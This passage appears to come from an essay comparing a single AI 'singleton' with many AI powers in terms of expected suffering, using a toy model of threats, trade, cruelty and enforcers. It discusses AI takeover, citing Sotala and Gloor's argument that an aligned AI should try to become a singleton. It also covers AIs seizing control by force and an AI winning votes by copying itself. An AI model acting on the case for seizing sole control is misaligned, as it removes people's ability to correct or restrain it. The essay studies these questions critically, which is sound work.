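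Parties with incompatible aims may also gain nothing from a compromise except the resources they would have spent on fighting. Tomasik considers one AI that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples. If neither minds risk, the first is indifferent between two thirds of all resources and a two-thirds chance of getting everything. This is why dividing power makes no difference to expected harm in the simplest version of the model.

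Trade should therefore restrain indifferent powers more easily than cruel ones. Tomasik compares computations that suffer while doing useful work to pollution, and suggests that agents who care could pay others to use painless methods. Suppose painless methods took 1% more resources and a compassionate power held 5% of the total. It could compensate all the others with 0.95% and still have 4.05% left. A sadist, by contrast, would want suffering for its own sake and might demand nearly everything it could have used to cause it. (A sadist who was content with a few victims would be much easier to buy off.)

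Some agents wouldn't accept any compromise. If an agent values resources in proportion to the square of their amount, half of everything is worth only a quarter as much to it as the whole, so it would rather take a 50% chance of getting everything than a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare, but one of them might be especially determined to become a singleton.

### What many mildly compassionate powers could achieve

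Powers can show restraint even if none of them cares a great deal about suffering. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* discusses things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming, but each values less than selfish goods. It tentatively favours distributing power relatively widely, because more people could then gain by funding such things together.

If each of 100 powers valued preventing a unit of suffering at 0.05 units of its own resources, and preventing it took one unit, no power would do it alone. But if each contributed one unit, together they would prevent 100 units of suffering, which each power would value at 5 units. They would all benefit from a binding agreement to contribute. A singleton with the same values would gain only 0.05 units for every unit it spent, so it would do nothing.

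This advantage is less certain than the example suggests. A singleton would have 100 times the resources of each power, and might spend some of them on reducing suffering once it had satisfied its selfish desires. The powers would also have to prevent free-riding on their agreement, which they may be unable to do if they are too far apart to check on each other.

Tomasik illustrates the problem of distance by imagining a congress for the Virgo Supercluster, which is about 110 million light years across. Representatives from the most distant regions would take 55 million years to arrive, and its decisions would take as long to travel back. A galaxy that broke its promises could destroy any inspectors. He suggests putting a similar mix of factions in every galaxy, so that the factions could watch each other locally.

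Rewarding restraint could also encourage extortion. If a compassionate power gave others resources in return for using painless methods, they would have a reason to pretend they had planned to use painful ones, or to start using them in order to demand more. In the starting case, raising *k* from 50% to 90% would reduce expected harm by 0.4 percentage points. If the same willingness to reward restraint led powers to use more than another 0.4% of resources on carrying out threats, the total harm would rise.

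### Superintelligence as both cause and cure

Sotala and Gloor see superintelligence as a possible cure for astronomical suffering as well as a cause. They argue that an AI with good values should try to become a singleton, partly to prevent unintended harm from competition.

For example, nearly everyone might welcome it if every country halved its military spending and put the savings into infrastructure, but no country wants to disarm first. Digital workers could face a worse version of this problem if, as Bostrom suggests is possible, unhappy minds are more productive than happy ones. Robin Hanson expects digital copies of human brains to be mostly happy even if they work most of the time, but Sotala and Gloor point out that this depends on whether what is profitable is also good for the workers.

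They also give a more general reason for pessimism. A good life needs many things to go right, while a single serious problem can ruin it. If competition changes society in ways that have little to do with anyone's welfare, many of the changes will probably be harmful. This makes suffering more likely, but we can't infer from it how much to expect. Digital minds also might not share the human tendency to feel bad events more strongly than good ones.

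In the model, suffering from competition would count against rule by many powers, as threats do. If competition caused as much suffering as spending 0.3% of resources on cruelty, the limit on threats in the starting case would fall from 0.5% to 0.2%.

### Who favours which order

Supporters of one power and supporters of many often make different assumptions about the model's quantities, or measure success differently.

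| Source | Preferred order | Assumptions that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein | Many powers, for human safety | Persistent conflict is rare, so *t* is low |
| *Multipolar AI is Underrated* | Leans towards many powers | Sole control attracts ruthless people (high *v*<sub>S</sub>), and attempts to gain it may start wars (high *w*) |
| Forethought | A relatively wide distribution of power | Many agents can gain by funding moral goods together (high *k*) |
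| Sotala and Gloor | A singleton with good values | Alignment can make *v*<sub>S</sub> very low |

Forethought could also support a different conclusion, because it warns that executed threats might destroy much of what trade achieves. A world can have both high restraint and many executed threats, so frequent cooperation between powers wouldn't be enough to show that threats are rare.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects few agents to want suffering for its own sake, but it worries about conflict between agents. In the model, this makes *v* low while *t* might be high, which favours a singleton. The Center's work focuses more on helping AIs cooperate, which could reduce *t* without anyone having to choose a ruler.

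*Multipolar AI is Underrated* says the risks of the two orders are hard to compare, and mainly argues that multipolar futures deserve more attention. It also appeals to history, linking centralized government with totalitarianism and genocide. But such governments had foreign rivals, and they committed some of their worst crimes during wars. History gives good reason to fear rulers whom their own people can't restrain, but it has no example of a ruler without any rivals.

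Some of the disagreement is about timing. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take the chance of alignment as given and ask how many AGIs would be safest, while Sotala and Gloor ask what an aligned superintelligence should do. Someone could consistently favour many powers while alignment is unreliable, and a singleton once people know how to give it good values. But whoever wants to become the singleton has a reason to claim that people already know how to do this.

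### One enforcer and many values

A third possibility is a single enforcer that bans threats and wars but lets many agents pursue different values. Since nobody could successfully resist the enforcer, this would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, but it might keep much of the restraint that comes from trade. In the starting case, expected harm would be 0.5% with a perfect enforcer, 1% with an ordinary singleton, and 0.5% plus *t* with many powers and no enforcer.

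Forethought warns that some parties might refuse a legal ban on threats. Extortionists would lose income under a ban, but their targets might be able to compensate them. In the earlier threat model, when half the targets conceded, the threatener gained an average of 4.5 units per threat, while targets lost an average of 5 units in payments and 50 in punishments. If the targets paid the threatener 5 units to accept a ban, both sides would be better off. But every power would then have a reason to become more threatening before the negotiations, so it could demand more compensation.

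A ban that covers only threats might leave a lot of cruelty in place, as in Sotala and Gloor's example of people governing their own planets as they please. It could also make the cruelty worse, since other powers could no longer threaten a cruel ruler to make it stop. If other powers prevented only 25% of cruelty under the ban, instead of 50%, expected harm would be 0.75% even without any threats between powers.

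The enforcer could also ban cruelty itself. If the ban prevented 90% of cruelty, expected harm would fall to 0.1%. But the enforcer would then have to inspect every territory and decide which minds can suffer. The more of this it did, the more its own values and mistakes would matter. If a majority of powers wrote the rules, they might also ban harmless things that only a minority valued, a danger Forethought mentions in discussing majority rule.

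### Who would control the enforcer

An enforcer strong enough to stop any war could also impose one agent's values on everyone if that agent captured it. Suppose the captor would have a 20% chance of being cruel, because ruthless agents would be the most likely to attempt a capture. Without capture, expected harm is 0.5%, as in the starting case with no threats. The enforcer would then have lower expected harm than an ordinary singleton, at 1%, only if the chance of capture were below about 2.6%. Even a yearly capture risk of 1 in 10 million would add up to nearly 10% over a million years, though a late capture would do less harm than an early one.

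The powers might govern the enforcer by voting. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) examines several arguments for democracy, including that it lowers the chance of revolution, corrects errors in policy, and helps people with reasonable disagreements reach a compromise, and discusses whether these arguments still hold in the far future. One difficulty is that an AI might win elections by copying itself. Giving votes in proportion to resources would avoid this, but would leave poor and powerless minds unprotected.

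Another option is to build an enforcer that nobody can change. It would be harder to capture, but any mistake in its rules could last as long as the enforcer itself. If its makers wrongly believed that simple digital workers couldn't suffer, there might be no way to extend the ban on cruelty to those workers.

The enforcer could also be split into many parts, each with little power. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives the example of seL4, the core of a secure operating system. Each component can use only the memory and other resources it has explicit permission to use, so an attacker who takes over one component gains little. Similarly, one part of an enforcer might inspect territories, another might decide whether someone had broken a rule, and a third might control weapons. But even if the software were proven to follow its rules, someone could still seize the machines it ran on.

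AIs that can read each other's code might need less central enforcement. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that they could solve collective problems through agreements, without a central authority. Such agreements wouldn't stop an agent that refused to join and already had the means to carry out threats, so at least some powers would still need to be able to use force.

### Whether the number of powers can disqualify a successor

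The model gives people who want to hand control to AI little support for a blanket rule against creating a singleton or against creating rival powers, because the number of powers matters only through its effect on the other quantities. A singleton could cause less suffering than many powers if its values were reliably good, but it could cause more if its values were doubtful and the many powers restrained each other and rarely carried out threats.

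It could still be a useful warning sign when people can't inspect the AIs' values directly. Suppose 1% of AIs are cruel, and a cruel AI is five times as likely as any other to seize sole control by force. An AI that seized control this way would then have about a 4.8% chance of being cruel. A singleton that other powers had created by agreement would give less reason for suspicion. A world in which many powers remained heavily armed for centuries might be a sign that they couldn't make binding agreements, even if they hadn't yet fought.

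The case against a singleton is stronger if people want to be able to correct mistakes. Many powers could later agree to form a singleton, but a singleton could prevent anyone from dividing its power again. This favours waiting to form a singleton while its values are uncertain, as long as the rival powers don't make irreversible threats or start a catastrophic war. A person might also object on principle to unchecked rule, even by a kind ruler. That would be a reason to reject a singleton regardless of how much suffering it caused.
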